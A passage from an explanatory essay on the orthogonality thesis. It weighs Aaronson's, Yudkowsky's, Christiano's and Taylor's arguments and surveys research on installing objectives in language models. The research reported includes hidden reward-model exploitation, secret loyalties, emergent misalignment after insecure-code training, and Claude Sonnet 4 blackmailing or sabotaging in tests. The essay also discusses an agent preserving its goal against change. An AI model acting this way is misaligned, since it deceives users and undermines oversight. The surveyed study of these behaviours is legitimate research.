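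Developers who couldn't control which goal an AI ended up with could still get the one they wanted by building many AIs and checking each one's goal. If one AI in 1,000 had the desired goal and developers could reliably recognise it, they would need about 1,000 attempts on average. If they couldn't recognise it, they wouldn't know whether any attempt had succeeded. Armstrong's arguments mostly concern which goals people could produce, and experiments on trained models are better evidence of how well developers can choose and verify them.

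### Aaronson's "practical version"

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects what he calls the "practically-relevant version" of the thesis and says he believes at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He grants that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some people who have mastered philosophy and science now care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it usually takes some effort to separate intelligence from good goals to this extent.

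Aaronson's main argument is that anyone who accepts the practical version can't think education improves people morally. On that view, education would help those who already share our values and make everyone else more dangerous. Aaronson believes education does improve people's goals, and he credits it with widening their empathy and helping to end slavery. He also describes the Second World War as a huge test of the thesis, and says the more moral side won partly because it attracted better scientists.

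In a reply to Yudkowsky below the post, Aaronson said he fully accepts that such agents exist in the space of possible designs. His objection concerns only the minds that people are "likely to design or to be able to design". Armstrong's practical thesis is about what people are able to build, not what they are likely to build, and Aaronson's remark about effort suggests that he thinks they could build a paperclip superintelligence if they tried. His example of heroin addiction also suggests that it might not take much effort, since a person needs only heroin to become addicted.

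The argument from education doesn't work either. Education may improve people because it builds on empathy they already have, which wouldn't show that it improves every kind of mind. Yudkowsky similarly objected that all of Aaronson's evidence comes from humans, who share most of their emotions. He expects an alien mind that reflects on its goals to settle on different ones than humans would. Aaronson conceded to another commenter that a believer in orthogonality could still value education, but would first have to ask what the student wants.

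The Second World War is weak evidence that intelligence leads to morality, even in humans, because many of the scientists who helped the Allies had fled the Nazis' persecution of Jews. Armstrong's list of scientists who behaved badly includes Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate who supported Hitler.

Aaronson has a better point about how people build AI. He expects future systems to resemble GPT, OpenAI's language model, and to learn about the world and about what they ought to do "as part of the same package". If so, the training that makes an AI more knowledgeable might also improve its goals, and producing a brilliant agent that only wants to make paperclips would take deliberate work. Armstrong's thesis allows for that work, so the two views are compatible. But an AI that learns from human writing will learn about cruelty as well as kindness, and it could learn what people think it ought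 to do without wanting to do it.

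## What training language models shows about choosing an AI's goals

In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran experiments in which they deliberately gave language models unusual objectives. These experiments test part of Armstrong's claim about what people could build. A language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then train it to act as an assistant. Most of the experiments use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a much smaller set of examples.

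The results concern dispositions to behave in certain ways, which may not be final goals. For example, a model may flatter nearly every user without having flattery as a final goal.

### Whether language models have goals

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for goals inside a model that was writing programs from a list of steps. They found a small set of internal components whose output indicates which step the model will write next, often several words or symbols before it begins. When they copied this output into an unfinished program in another programming language, the model wrote the same step there up to 96% of the time. While writing a step, the model seemed to keep working out which step it was on from the task description and the code so far, rather than holding it in memory. When the researchers replaced the description that such components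 were reading with a different one, the model switched to a step from the new description about 94% of the time.

Philosophers who think of an intention as a single state that lasts until the job is done would not say that a language model sorting a list for a user has a goal. Others would, because they require only that something in the agent represents the aim whenever the aim affects behaviour. For orthogonality, it matters more that the steps came from the user's prompt, since the model may have no final goal involving lists.

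Fine-tuned models may also lack stable goals. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, asked models 175 clear questions 20 times each. Another model then sorted each set of answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If a fraction pₖ of the answers takes position k, the effective number of positions is:

**e^H, where H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ**

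An even split between two positions gives an effective number of positions of 2. Ordinary chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06. In fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, H was higher by 0.10 to 0.85, and an increase of 0.85 multiplies the effective number by about 2.3. A version trained on insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Another, trained on facts that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when asked who the user was as when asked who it was. That model had learned to bring up Hitler, which is hard to describe as having his goals. Mixing ordinary examples into the training restored normal coherence in two other models, so fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect.

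### Installing an unusual objective

Much of this work follows *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, even if users would not like it. (A reward model is a program that scores another model's answers during training, in place of human raters.) They taught the language model about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that this training had not covered, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits. The effect on its ability is unclear. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) lists the experiment among those that reported only how often the intended behaviour appeared.

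In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 dispositions, such as flattering users, opposing the regulation of AI or being secretly loyal to a particular country. In 50 scenarios designed to bring out its disposition, every version showed that disposition more strongly than the original model did. However, the researchers had trained the models to play a fictional AI called PRISM-4, and told them during the tests that they were PRISM-4. A disposition that belongs to a role is weaker evidence about choosing an AI's goals than one that appears whatever the model is doing.

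Doing something more often than the original model is also a weak test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter one, fixed in advance, to 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its disposition on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the researchers had to be confident that its rate was more than 20 percentage points above the unmodified model's. Only seven models passed.

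*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b trained to serve either the program that grades its work, the user, or OpenAI's leadership. When asked whom they served, the versions trained to serve the grader and the leadership named a wrong authority on at most 1% and 2% of questions, respectively. The version trained to serve the user, the role closest to what an assistant normally does, was the least successful. It named the grader on 5% of questions and the leadership on 7%.

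Companies also train the general character of their assistants. Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it intends for its assistant in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) and uses the document in training. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published a method of this kind in *Open Character Training* (2025) and used it to give 11 characters to three small models, including poetic, sarcastic, loving and malicious characters.

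Maiya and colleagues tested how far each character extended by having the models choose one of two traits to adopt, from a list of about 150, without naming it. Another model then inferred the choice from the reply. Training made the models choose the desired traits more often and the opposite traits less often, although the descriptions used in training covered only the desired ones. The models also mostly stayed in character when told to stop role-playing. The average correlation between the three models' rankings of the traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training in the loving character. This kind of convergence came from the shared training, not from the models' intelligence. Training the same models in the malicious character changed their preferences in roughly the opposite direction.

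These experiments show that people can deliberately give language models odd dispositions. None of these dispositions is as strange as wanting only paperclips, though, and human writing contains plenty of flatterers and saboteurs for a model to learn from.

### The effect on ability

If installing an odd objective always made a model less able, that would be some evidence against orthogonality. The results of Maiya and colleagues seem at first to fit this pattern, because all three of their models scored lower on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, after being trained to have a malicious character. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67.4% to 53.9%, compared with 65.3% after training with a loving character. The other two models fell by less than one point and by about four.

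But the malicious character's description included giving people plausible information that would mislead them, and many of its training examples contained subtly wrong answers. A low score on a test of facts may therefore mean that the model has learned this malicious disposition and gives wrong answers, not that it doesn't know the right ones. The test can't distinguish between the two. On WinoGrande, which tests common-sense understanding of sentences, the malicious Llama lost about four points and the malicious Qwen 2.5 7B gained nearly eight.

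Sheshadri and colleagues tested three of their models, which kept 95.4% of the original model's performance at following instructions, averaged over four tests. The models sometimes invented facts, went off topic or produced inappropriate content. Graham and colleagues found that most of their models were as good at school mathematics after fine-tuning as before, but those trained on insecure code lost 16 percentage points and those trained on cheating at tasks lost 20.

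Testing whether such losses come from the objective requires installing the same objective in different ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace did this with 80 small models, each of which followed a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The first released versions kept 85.7% of the original model's conversation score. The researchers then retrained all 80 with the same rules but a different method, and recovered a significant part of the loss. That part must have come from the training method, because the rules had not changed.

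Removing a disposition need not affect ability either. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that later training on harmless examples could erase an installed behaviour while preserving the model's abilities. None of these studies shows a loss of ability that clearly comes from the objective itself, but they could easily have missed a small one because the margin of error on the MMLU scores was more than three points.

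### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to have one disposition can also give it others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with insecure code and no mention of the security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence to make quick money and arguing for wiping out humanity. On eight chosen questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class.

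Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and mathematics. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money. Training on correct answers in the same fields did not have this effect. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so it cannot just be the loss of that training.

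Rates of misaligned answers vary widely between studies. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27%, 35% and 27% of prompts from other fields. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was ordinary conversation, and only one of six models showed a significant effect, at 18%. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), Gupta, Nutter and colleagues trained models on harmless but odd preferences and got rates of 5.9% and 4.5%. Another study had reported 4.0% after training on misaligned code, so a rate of a few percent may show only that training disturbed the model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the data.

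The most systematic comparison is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who trained eight models on each of 13 sets of data. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on questions outside the field of training. If a model behaves badly at rate r before training and r′ afterwards, they define the shift as:

**(r′ − r) / (1 − r)**

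A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, is a shift of 0.5, or half the largest possible increase. The table gives each model's average shift and the change in its average score on three tests of ability.

| Model | Shift towards bad behaviour | Change in ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
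| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

For 12 of the 13 sets, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers. The shifts were then close to zero, so the bad answers caused the shifts, not fine-tuning itself. Gemma-4-31B had a small average shift but still shifted by 0.425 on deception. Six of the eight models changed by less than two points in ability, and four of those six still shifted by about 0.2 or more.

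### Why the behaviour spreads

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues attribute the effect to a character that the model had already learned to imitate. They found that an internal feature associated with toxic characters became more active after the bad training. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results in four other models. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

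Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject this explanation. They measured how close each test prompt was to the training data in the original model's internal representation, and found that the trained model gave more malicious answers to closer prompts. The correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, though they averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which tends to strengthen a correlation. When they rewrote training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, misalignment fell by about half on average. When they simply told a model to act as an evil character, distance made no difference. They conclude that fine-tuning does not switch the whole model to an evil character.

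In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a model's internal state before fine-tuning partly predicts how it will answer each question afterwards. This counts against a complete change of character. But training might strengthen a villainous character mainly on prompts that resemble the training data, in which case both explanations would be partly right. The experiments that directly strengthened and weakened features are good evidence that such characters have some role.

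If models learn these associations from human writing, that fits Aaronson's suggestion that an AI learns about the world and about right and wrong together. The associations give much less support to his doubts about orthogonality, because they link one disposition to another, such as careless coding to cruelty, and most of the models became worse behaved without becoming much less able. An engineer might find it hard to build an AI that gives bad medical advice and is otherwise kind, but that would not show that intelligence makes an AI kind.

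### Installing exactly the chosen disposition

Bundles do make it harder to install one disposition and nothing else. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter, and compared how often they did so inside and outside the field of training. The two rates were related by:

**Φ⁻¹(rate outside) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate inside)**

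Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If α were −1 and β were 0.5, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice in the other field 16% of the time. A model at 84% in medicine would be at 31% in the other field. Roughly the same line fitted models of different sizes from different companies. Changing ordinary training settings mostly moved a model along the line, so the behaviour spread less only if the model also learned less of it. Restricting which part of the model could change made the line flatter for unsafe advice, but not for flattery.

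Developers face another difficulty when the same examples fit several goals, as with the AI that might want either paperclips or bent steel wire. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found a way to influence which goal a model learns. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on identical conversations that expressed a preference for some cheeses over others. They had first trained one copy on documents that explained these tastes as a preference for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them as a preference for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. This is good evidence that developers can choose between two goals they have thought of, but it doesn't show that they could exclude a goal they haven't considered.

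Anthropic found the same problem in its own assistant. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time in invented situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on situations like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader set of checks, so the results on the original test alone made the problem look closer to solved than it was.

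Training on conversations in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well on the test with far less data, and did better on the broader checks. Kutasov and colleagues also hoped that if they taught Claude a detailed account of its intended character, training on part of that character would bring out the rest. They were relying on dispositions tending to occur together, this time to produce good behaviour.

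Other attempts were less precise. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained small models on an intended set of values from the start, then compared how the models ranked 16 values with the intended ranking. Their rankings were closer to the intended one than those of models trained in other ways, but no model's match was significantly better than chance. Training on the intended values left the models' general ability mostly intact.

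Sheshadri and colleagues accidentally trained some of their models to continue past their own reply and write the user's next message, because of a fault in the data. They found this when they scanned 11,060 transcripts for unintended behaviour. After they corrected the data, the rate in the worst affected model fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the few remaining cases were false alarms. This behaviour was easy to recognise once someone looked, but an unintended goal that seldom affected behaviour might not be.

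A model's existing dispositions can also persist through later training. Developers can often give a model a disposition close to the one they chose, but these experiments don't show that developers can install exactly that disposition or confirm that they have.

### Much more capable systems

The models in these experiments are far less capable than a superintelligence, and most are much weaker than the best models of 2026. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and how far the effects of bad training spread. The two most recently released models were the least affected, but this may not mean that newer models are harder to corrupt. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed at all, and they suspect this is because their training method could reach only part of the model's unusual design. A builder who wanted to give that model a bad disposition could try other methods.

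*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models and found that the more capable ones had more consistent preferences. A much more capable system might therefore pursue an installed objective more steadily than the self-contradicting models that Graham and colleagues tested. But it might equally keep the preferences it had before anyone tried to change them.

Most of these researchers also changed a model after others had finished building it, while Armstrong worried about the long process by which people might reach superintelligence. Two results, neither from an AI that was redesigning itself, give mixed evidence on whether a disposition would survive such a process. The improvements in Claude lasted through later stages of its training, but the harmless training in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* erased an installed behaviour.

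In these experiments, people made capable models malicious with modest effort, which is fairly strong evidence against the idea that today's levels of ability already push every model towards good values. The results give little reason to reject the view that models start to converge on good values only far above human intelligence, since we would expect the same results if that view were true.

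## The strong thesis: no difficulty beyond that of the goal

Yudkowsky's strong thesis says that giving an AI an odd goal doesn't make it plan any worse. The orthogonality thesis itself allows for worse planning, because it requires only that a paperclip agent of each ability be possible, even if that agent needs a far bigger computer than a benevolent agent would.

Yudkowsky's weak thesis, in the Arbital article, is that some possible agent pursues the goal of making paperclips, because that goal is tractable. The strong thesis adds that "the agent is as tractable as the goal". The agent need not be "twisted or complicated or inefficient", or have odd blind spots when it thinks about itself. The only hard part of its thinking is working out which actions would lead to many paperclips.

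### Tractable and intractable goals

Making paperclips is tractable because people already know how to find good plans for it. In Yudkowsky's example of an intractable goal, an agent wants the SHA-512 hash of a digital description of the universe's quantum state to be zero as often as possible. SHA-512 is a standard function that turns any digital file into a string of 512 bits, called its hash. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash in a way that nobody can predict without computing it.

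If hashes behave like random strings, any given state has a chance of 1 in 2⁵¹², or about 1 in 10¹⁵⁴, of hashing to zero. To improve on chance, the agent would have to know the exact state of the whole universe, including its own, and predict how each possible action would change it. Even a superintelligence couldn't do this, so as far as it could tell, every action would produce the same expected number of zeros.

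If an agent can't achieve a goal because the goal itself is too difficult, that is not a counterexample to the strong thesis. Humans couldn't achieve the goal either, even if aliens offered to pay us for it.

Some goals are more tractable than others. If a theorem would take the best mathematicians a century to prove, an agent that wants the proof for its own sake may also need a century. The strong thesis implies only that the agent need not take longer because of what it wants. Yudkowsky applies a similar condition to benevolence. His thesis covers "nice" AIs to the extent that someone paid a billion dollars to be nice could say how, and could name something physically achievable to do.

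### The work of continuing to want something

An agent may also have to make sure that it keeps wanting paperclips and that any successor it builds will want them too. Yudkowsky counts only the search for outward actions as part of the goal's own difficulty, so he excludes this work.

Suppose a paperclip agent uses 100 units of computing power to plan how to make paperclips and another 20 to keep its goal. A benevolent agent uses 100 units to plan how to help people and none to stay benevolent, perhaps because reflection pushes every mind towards benevolence. If the 20 units counted as part of the difficulty of making paperclips, the strong thesis would be true of both agents. Its defenders could count any other handicap the same way, which would make the thesis true by definition. Yudkowsky wants it to be true in practice, so he accepts that it would be false if every goal except kindness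 were especially difficult to keep.

A difficulty that was the same for all goals would be less of a problem. If every agent needed 20 units to keep its goal, the paperclip agent would be at no disadvantage.

Yudkowsky's example of Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to murder people suggests that intelligent agents will protect their goals by default. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes this, arguing that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a necessary means to any goal it has. If an agent wants paperclips on Monday and drops that goal on Tuesday, it is not pursuing its goals badly by making no paperclips on Tuesday, because it no longer has that goal.

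That seems right about what rationality requires. But someone could build an agent that always takes whichever action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. On Monday, this agent would treat dropping the goal as one more action, predict that it would lead to fewer paperclips, and reject it. The paper's argument suggests that a designer might have to build in this habit, because intelligence alone would not supply it. That would count against the strong thesis if the habit were harder to build into a paperclip agent than into a kind one, but the argument gives no reason to think it is.

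### The argument from payment

Yudkowsky's main argument for the strong thesis starts from an offer by rich and powerful aliens:

1. The aliens credibly promise us a million dollars for every paperclip we make.
2. We would have no special difficulty in forecasting how many paperclips each policy would produce, or in searching for a policy that would produce many.
3. Those questions have the same answers whether or not anyone is paying.
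4. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could therefore plan as well as we could.

The size of the reward hardly matters to the planning, and an agent that cares about only one thing need not neglect everything else. Yudkowsky points out that even if the aliens offered a galaxy's worth of resources for each paperclip, and everyone on Earth put paperclips first, we would still grow food and eat it, because we would see that starving people make few paperclips.

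He also applies the argument to a superintelligence. For a given amount of computing power and any tractable goal U, the claim is:

**best result for U by an agent that wants U ≥ best result for U by an agent paid for U**

The argument assumes that an agent can plan in the same way whether it wants a goal for its own sake or is paid to pursue it. People often don't. A violinist who loves music may practise more attentively than one who plays for the fee, and may also refuse to play what the audience wants. But these differences come from human psychology, and the strong thesis requires only that one possible agent design lack them.

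In one respect, the agent that wants paperclips has the simpler task, because it only has to plan how to make them. The paid agent must also plan how to collect the money and spend it on what it really wants.

Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* that an agent that wants resources for their own sake would be barely better at acquiring them than one that needs them to make paperclips. A critic might object that the first agent has a simpler task, since it can stop once it has the resources, and that the most capable agents would therefore all be hoarders. But the two agents would need almost the same plan. To bring matter under its control, a paperclip agent might plan to explore space, and for that to build probes, gather titanium, lay rails for the cart that carries it and, some 25 levels down, push a lever. It must also check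 that each step doesn't interfere with the ones above it, and a hoarder would need almost all the same checks. Most of the work goes into designing probes and factories, so the further aim of making paperclips adds little.

An agent can carry out many of the lower steps without considering the final goal. It can lay rails well, for example, without considering what the titanium is for. It needs to look further ahead only when a choice might have large distant effects, as when it decides whether to build a second superintelligence that cares only about laying rails. Yudkowsky compares this with the best chess programs, which choose moves by their effect on the chance of winning. They are not collections of competing parts for protecting the queen or controlling the centre regardless of what happens later.

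This reply is convincing when the final goal is easy to check, as when an agent asks whether some titanium could still be made into paperclips. Other goals might affect every step. Yudkowsky considers an agent devoted to a flourishing future, which might have to make sure that none of its own computations is sentient. He supposes that such checks could require 5% more computation. He argues that the agent should accept this, because helpers that avoided the extra computation by hoarding resources and never giving them back would be worse than useless.

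That is a good reason for the agent not to build hoarders, but it doesn't help an agent that has to compete with a hoarder someone else built. On the other hand, the 5% may not count against the strong thesis. An agent paid to bring about a flourishing future would need the same checks, so they seem to be part of the difficulty of the goal itself.

Being paid has two other advantages that are harder to dismiss. One is that the aliens decide what counts as a paperclip, so if physics turns out to be stranger than expected, the paid agent can find out what they will pay for. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has to rely on its own idea of one. A designer might reduce this problem by giving the agent a standard to consult, but that takes extra work.

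The paid agent can also admit that paperclips are pointless and keep making them for the money. Yudkowsky accepts that the strong thesis would be false if an agent could keep wanting paperclips for their own sake only by being too limited to notice how pointless they are. He thinks no such limit is necessary, and the earlier arguments about knowing what people value without sharing those values support him. The argument from payment does not, because the paid agent wants money, and noticing that paperclips are pointless doesn't weaken that motive. The argument strongly supports the claim about planning but leaves open whether keeping the goal adds any difficulty.

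### Whether 95% would be enough

Arbital let readers record how likely they thought the thesis was, and Christiano was surprised to see votes of 99%. He argued in the comments that such confidence "seems clearly crazy" if the thesis is about agents that use their resources efficiently. Yudkowsky asked whether they were discussing the same claim, and whether the thesis would be true if a paperclip agent could think 95% as efficiently as any other agent with equal resources and have about equal technology.

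Christiano had assumed that the strong thesis meant asymptotic equivalence, where the paperclip agent's relative efficiency approaches 100% as agents become more sophisticated. Even a fixed loss of 5% fails this test. If the agent had to be only 50% as efficient, he would call the thesis "very likely", but he still thought 99% confidence was too high. He also pointed out that the thesis has to hold for any goal, and he thought human values were a much more likely exception than paperclips.

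Yudkowsky replied that he had chosen 99% carefully. He asked whether Christiano agreed that an AI with human values and 95% efficiency would be at no disadvantage in colonising other galaxies, or in taking over the world if AI's intelligence increased very rapidly, and at little disadvantage if it increased more slowly. Christiano answered that a loss of this size would be "regrettable but certainly not catastrophic", and gave a rough model.

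Two projects compete, and the more productive one takes over the world. Productivity varies by luck and is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. One standard deviation of luck multiplies or divides a project's productivity by two. If one project's typical productivity is a fraction f of the other's, and their luck is independent, then:

**chance that the handicapped project wins = Φ(log₂ f / √2)**

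Here Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. On a scale of doublings, each project's luck has a standard deviation of 1, so the difference in luck between two projects has a standard deviation of √2. With a 5% handicap, f is 0.95 and log₂ f is −0.074. Dividing by √2 gives −0.052, and Φ(−0.052) is about 0.48, so the handicapped project wins about 48% of the time, the figure Christiano gives. With a 50% handicap, log₂ f is −1, dividing by √2 gives −0.707, and the chance of winning falls to about 24%.

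The result depends on how much luck there is. If one standard deviation of luck changed productivity by only 10%, instead of doubling or halving it, a 5% handicap would reduce the chance of winning to about 35%. Christiano notes that the handicap also matters more over a longer contest if luck averages out. If each project's result were the average of 25 independent periods on the logarithmic scale, the chance of winning would fall from the original 48% to about 40%.

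A handicap also does more harm when there are more competitors. Among ten equal projects, each has a 10% chance of coming first. A 5% handicap would lower one project's chance to about 8.9%, a loss of about a ninth, compared with about a twenty-fourth when there is only one rival. Christiano put the overall loss from such a handicap at perhaps tenths of a percent after taking account of his other views, including the possibility that the projects with good values would probably win anyway.

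He insisted on the stricter standard because people can easily, and carelessly, argue that one approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective. In his model, a project at 10% would win about 1% of the time, and one at 0.0001% would practically never win. Someone who has to show that the gap disappears as systems grow is less likely to make this mistake.

A 5% loss would make the strong thesis false as Yudkowsky wrote it, because the loss would be a difficulty beyond that of the goal. Paperclip agents, or benevolent ones, could still compete despite it. A more careful version of the thesis would specify how large a loss it allows.

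### Where a loss of efficiency might come from

Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano was imagining that superintelligences could pursue only something like internal reward, or that no large, self-improving agent could efficiently keep a single goal. Christiano said both roughly described his worries, and that too little was known to separate them clearly. He gave three examples.

In one scenario, a powerful agent contains many internal processes, and some of them become good at spreading themselves instead of serving the agent's goal. The agent has to keep suppressing these, as a body does cancer. An agent that wants only to expand its influence might save some of this effort by letting its character drift towards whatever spreads best. But it may not save any if all competent behaviour requires controlling these processes, which Christiano acknowledges is possible.

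Another example is Christiano's milder form of the earlier worry that we might only be able to build AIs with goals about sensory input. Perhaps the most useful algorithms all work by improving some sensory signal, and an agent can direct them at the outside world only by spending a constant fraction of its resources. An agent that wanted to make paperclips would then fall behind one that wanted only to see them through its camera, whatever their size.

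Christiano's last example concerns the storage a goal takes up. Suppose an agent can't build purposeful behaviour from parts that contain no information about its purpose, so every part above a certain size must contain some. He imagines a system that devotes only 0.0000001% of its storage to its goal. If the goal takes a megabyte to describe, a part that holds the whole description at this rate must have at least a petabyte (a billion megabytes) of storage. Smaller parts would have to work without the full description or give it a larger share of their storage.

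Whether this loss fades depends on how many copies of its goal the agent needs. If a goal of size g appears once in a system of size S, it takes up a fraction g/S of the system, which approaches zero as the system grows. If the agent consists of parts of size s and each needs its own copy, the fraction is g/s however many parts there are. The agent would never reach the asymptotic equivalence that Christiano asks for, and agents with complex goals, such as human welfare, would lose more than agents with simple ones. But the loss could still be tiny if the parts can be very large.

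Christiano did not claim that any of these losses is real. He wrote that he would not be especially confident even without particular examples, because people understand so little about how such agents would work. That is a fair reason to doubt a figure of 99%, but it does not show how large the loss might be.

A more recent critic argues more confidently, in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, that a simple goal such as making paperclips carries a "compute penalty". The agent must maintain a usable concept of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, keep valuing paperclips after it learns that the goal was an accident of training, and refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. This takes effort, and the critic expects such an agent to lose to rivals that directly pursue greater intelligence. The critic accepts Yudkowsky's point that a paperclip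 agent can do science and gather resources as means to its goal, but denies that this settles which agents would win.

Rivals would face part of this penalty too. An agent seeking "more intelligence" would also have to translate that idea into new physics, and intelligence may be no easier to define than a paperclip. An agent paid to make paperclips would need much of the same translation, so by Yudkowsky's standard that part of the difficulty comes from the goal itself. The rest is the difficulty of resisting change, which the post does not estimate.

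### Whether goals and intelligence are separate parts

The argument from payment fits a picture of the mind as a planner that one could attach to any goal. Taylor doubts that advanced agents divide into a planner and a separate goal. According to her obliqueness thesis, an agent's goals tend to change as it becomes more intelligent, but greater intelligence does not make all agents' goals converge. She therefore rejects both the strong thesis and convergence.

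She takes the strong thesis to imply something about the length L of the shortest program for an agent:

**L(agent) ≈ L(intelligence) + L(goal) + a constant**

She objects that some goals can reuse parts of the machinery that makes the agent intelligent. Suppose that machinery takes a million bits to describe, and each of two goals takes 10,000 bits to describe from scratch. If the machinery already contains 9,000 of the bits needed for one goal, adding that goal takes only 1,000 more, while adding the other still takes 10,000. Some combinations of intelligence and goal are therefore more natural than others.

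This refutes the formula, but not the strong thesis as Yudkowsky states it. Sharing makes some agents simpler than the sum of their parts, but he denies only that an agent must be more complicated than its goal requires. The difference is also less than 1% of the program's length and might not affect how well either agent plans.

Taylor also argues that beliefs and values are partly interchangeable. Suppose one person thinks rain and sun are equally likely. For her, carrying an umbrella is worth 6 if it rains and 1 if it doesn't, and leaving it at home is worth 0 and 4. Carrying it is worth 3.5 on average and leaving it is worth 2, so she carries it. A second person thinks rain is twice as likely as sun, but cares half as much about what happens when it rains. His averages are 7/3 and 4/3, which are in the same proportion as hers, so he also carries his umbrella. An observer couldn't tell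 from choices of this sort which of them has the odd beliefs and which has the odd values.

Taylor infers that because intelligence clearly restricts what an agent can believe, it probably restricts values too, though she considers this one of her weaker arguments. She notes that Yudkowsky's alien example also replaces a strange desire for paperclips with a strange belief about payment. She suggests imagining that the payment comes in the far future, or in another universe, so that the belief works more like a final goal.

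The exchange seems to support Yudkowsky's position more than it weakens it. If two agents act alike in every situation, they are equally effective, however we describe them. A clever agent that investigates the aliens may also find that they don't exist and give up its belief, but nothing it finds would count against a desire for paperclips in the same way.

Her other main example is logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. It works like a market in which computer programs bet on which statements will turn out to be true, and the prices serve as probabilities. If some statements were about how valuable various outcomes are, their prices would shift as the market ran. They would become more consistent with one another, but nothing would force them all to a single answer, so a goal expressed this way would neither stay fixed nor converge.

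Logical induction, a leading theory of limited reasoning, does not divide into beliefs that change with thinking and values that stay fixed. The strong thesis requires only one efficient design with that division. Logical induction is far too slow to use, so it is a poor guide to what efficient designs must look like, but Yudkowsky can't give an efficient example of a design with the division either.

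Taylor adds that simple designs for separating goals from beliefs often go wrong when theorists imagine running them on a huge scale. A search through vast numbers of programs may find one that has its own goals and takes control. This is close to Christiano's worry about processes that spread themselves. Her examples are theoretical designs, and the danger would threaten a benevolent agent as much as a paperclip agent. It counts against the strong thesis only if guarding against it is harder for some goals than for others.

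In *orthogonality is expensive*, Beren Millidge makes the more practical point that an AI needs extra computation to be able to switch to any goal while operating. He distinguishes this ability, orthogonality at runtime, from orthogonality in design, which means that people could build an AI to pursue any goal. His criticism applies only to orthogonality at runtime.

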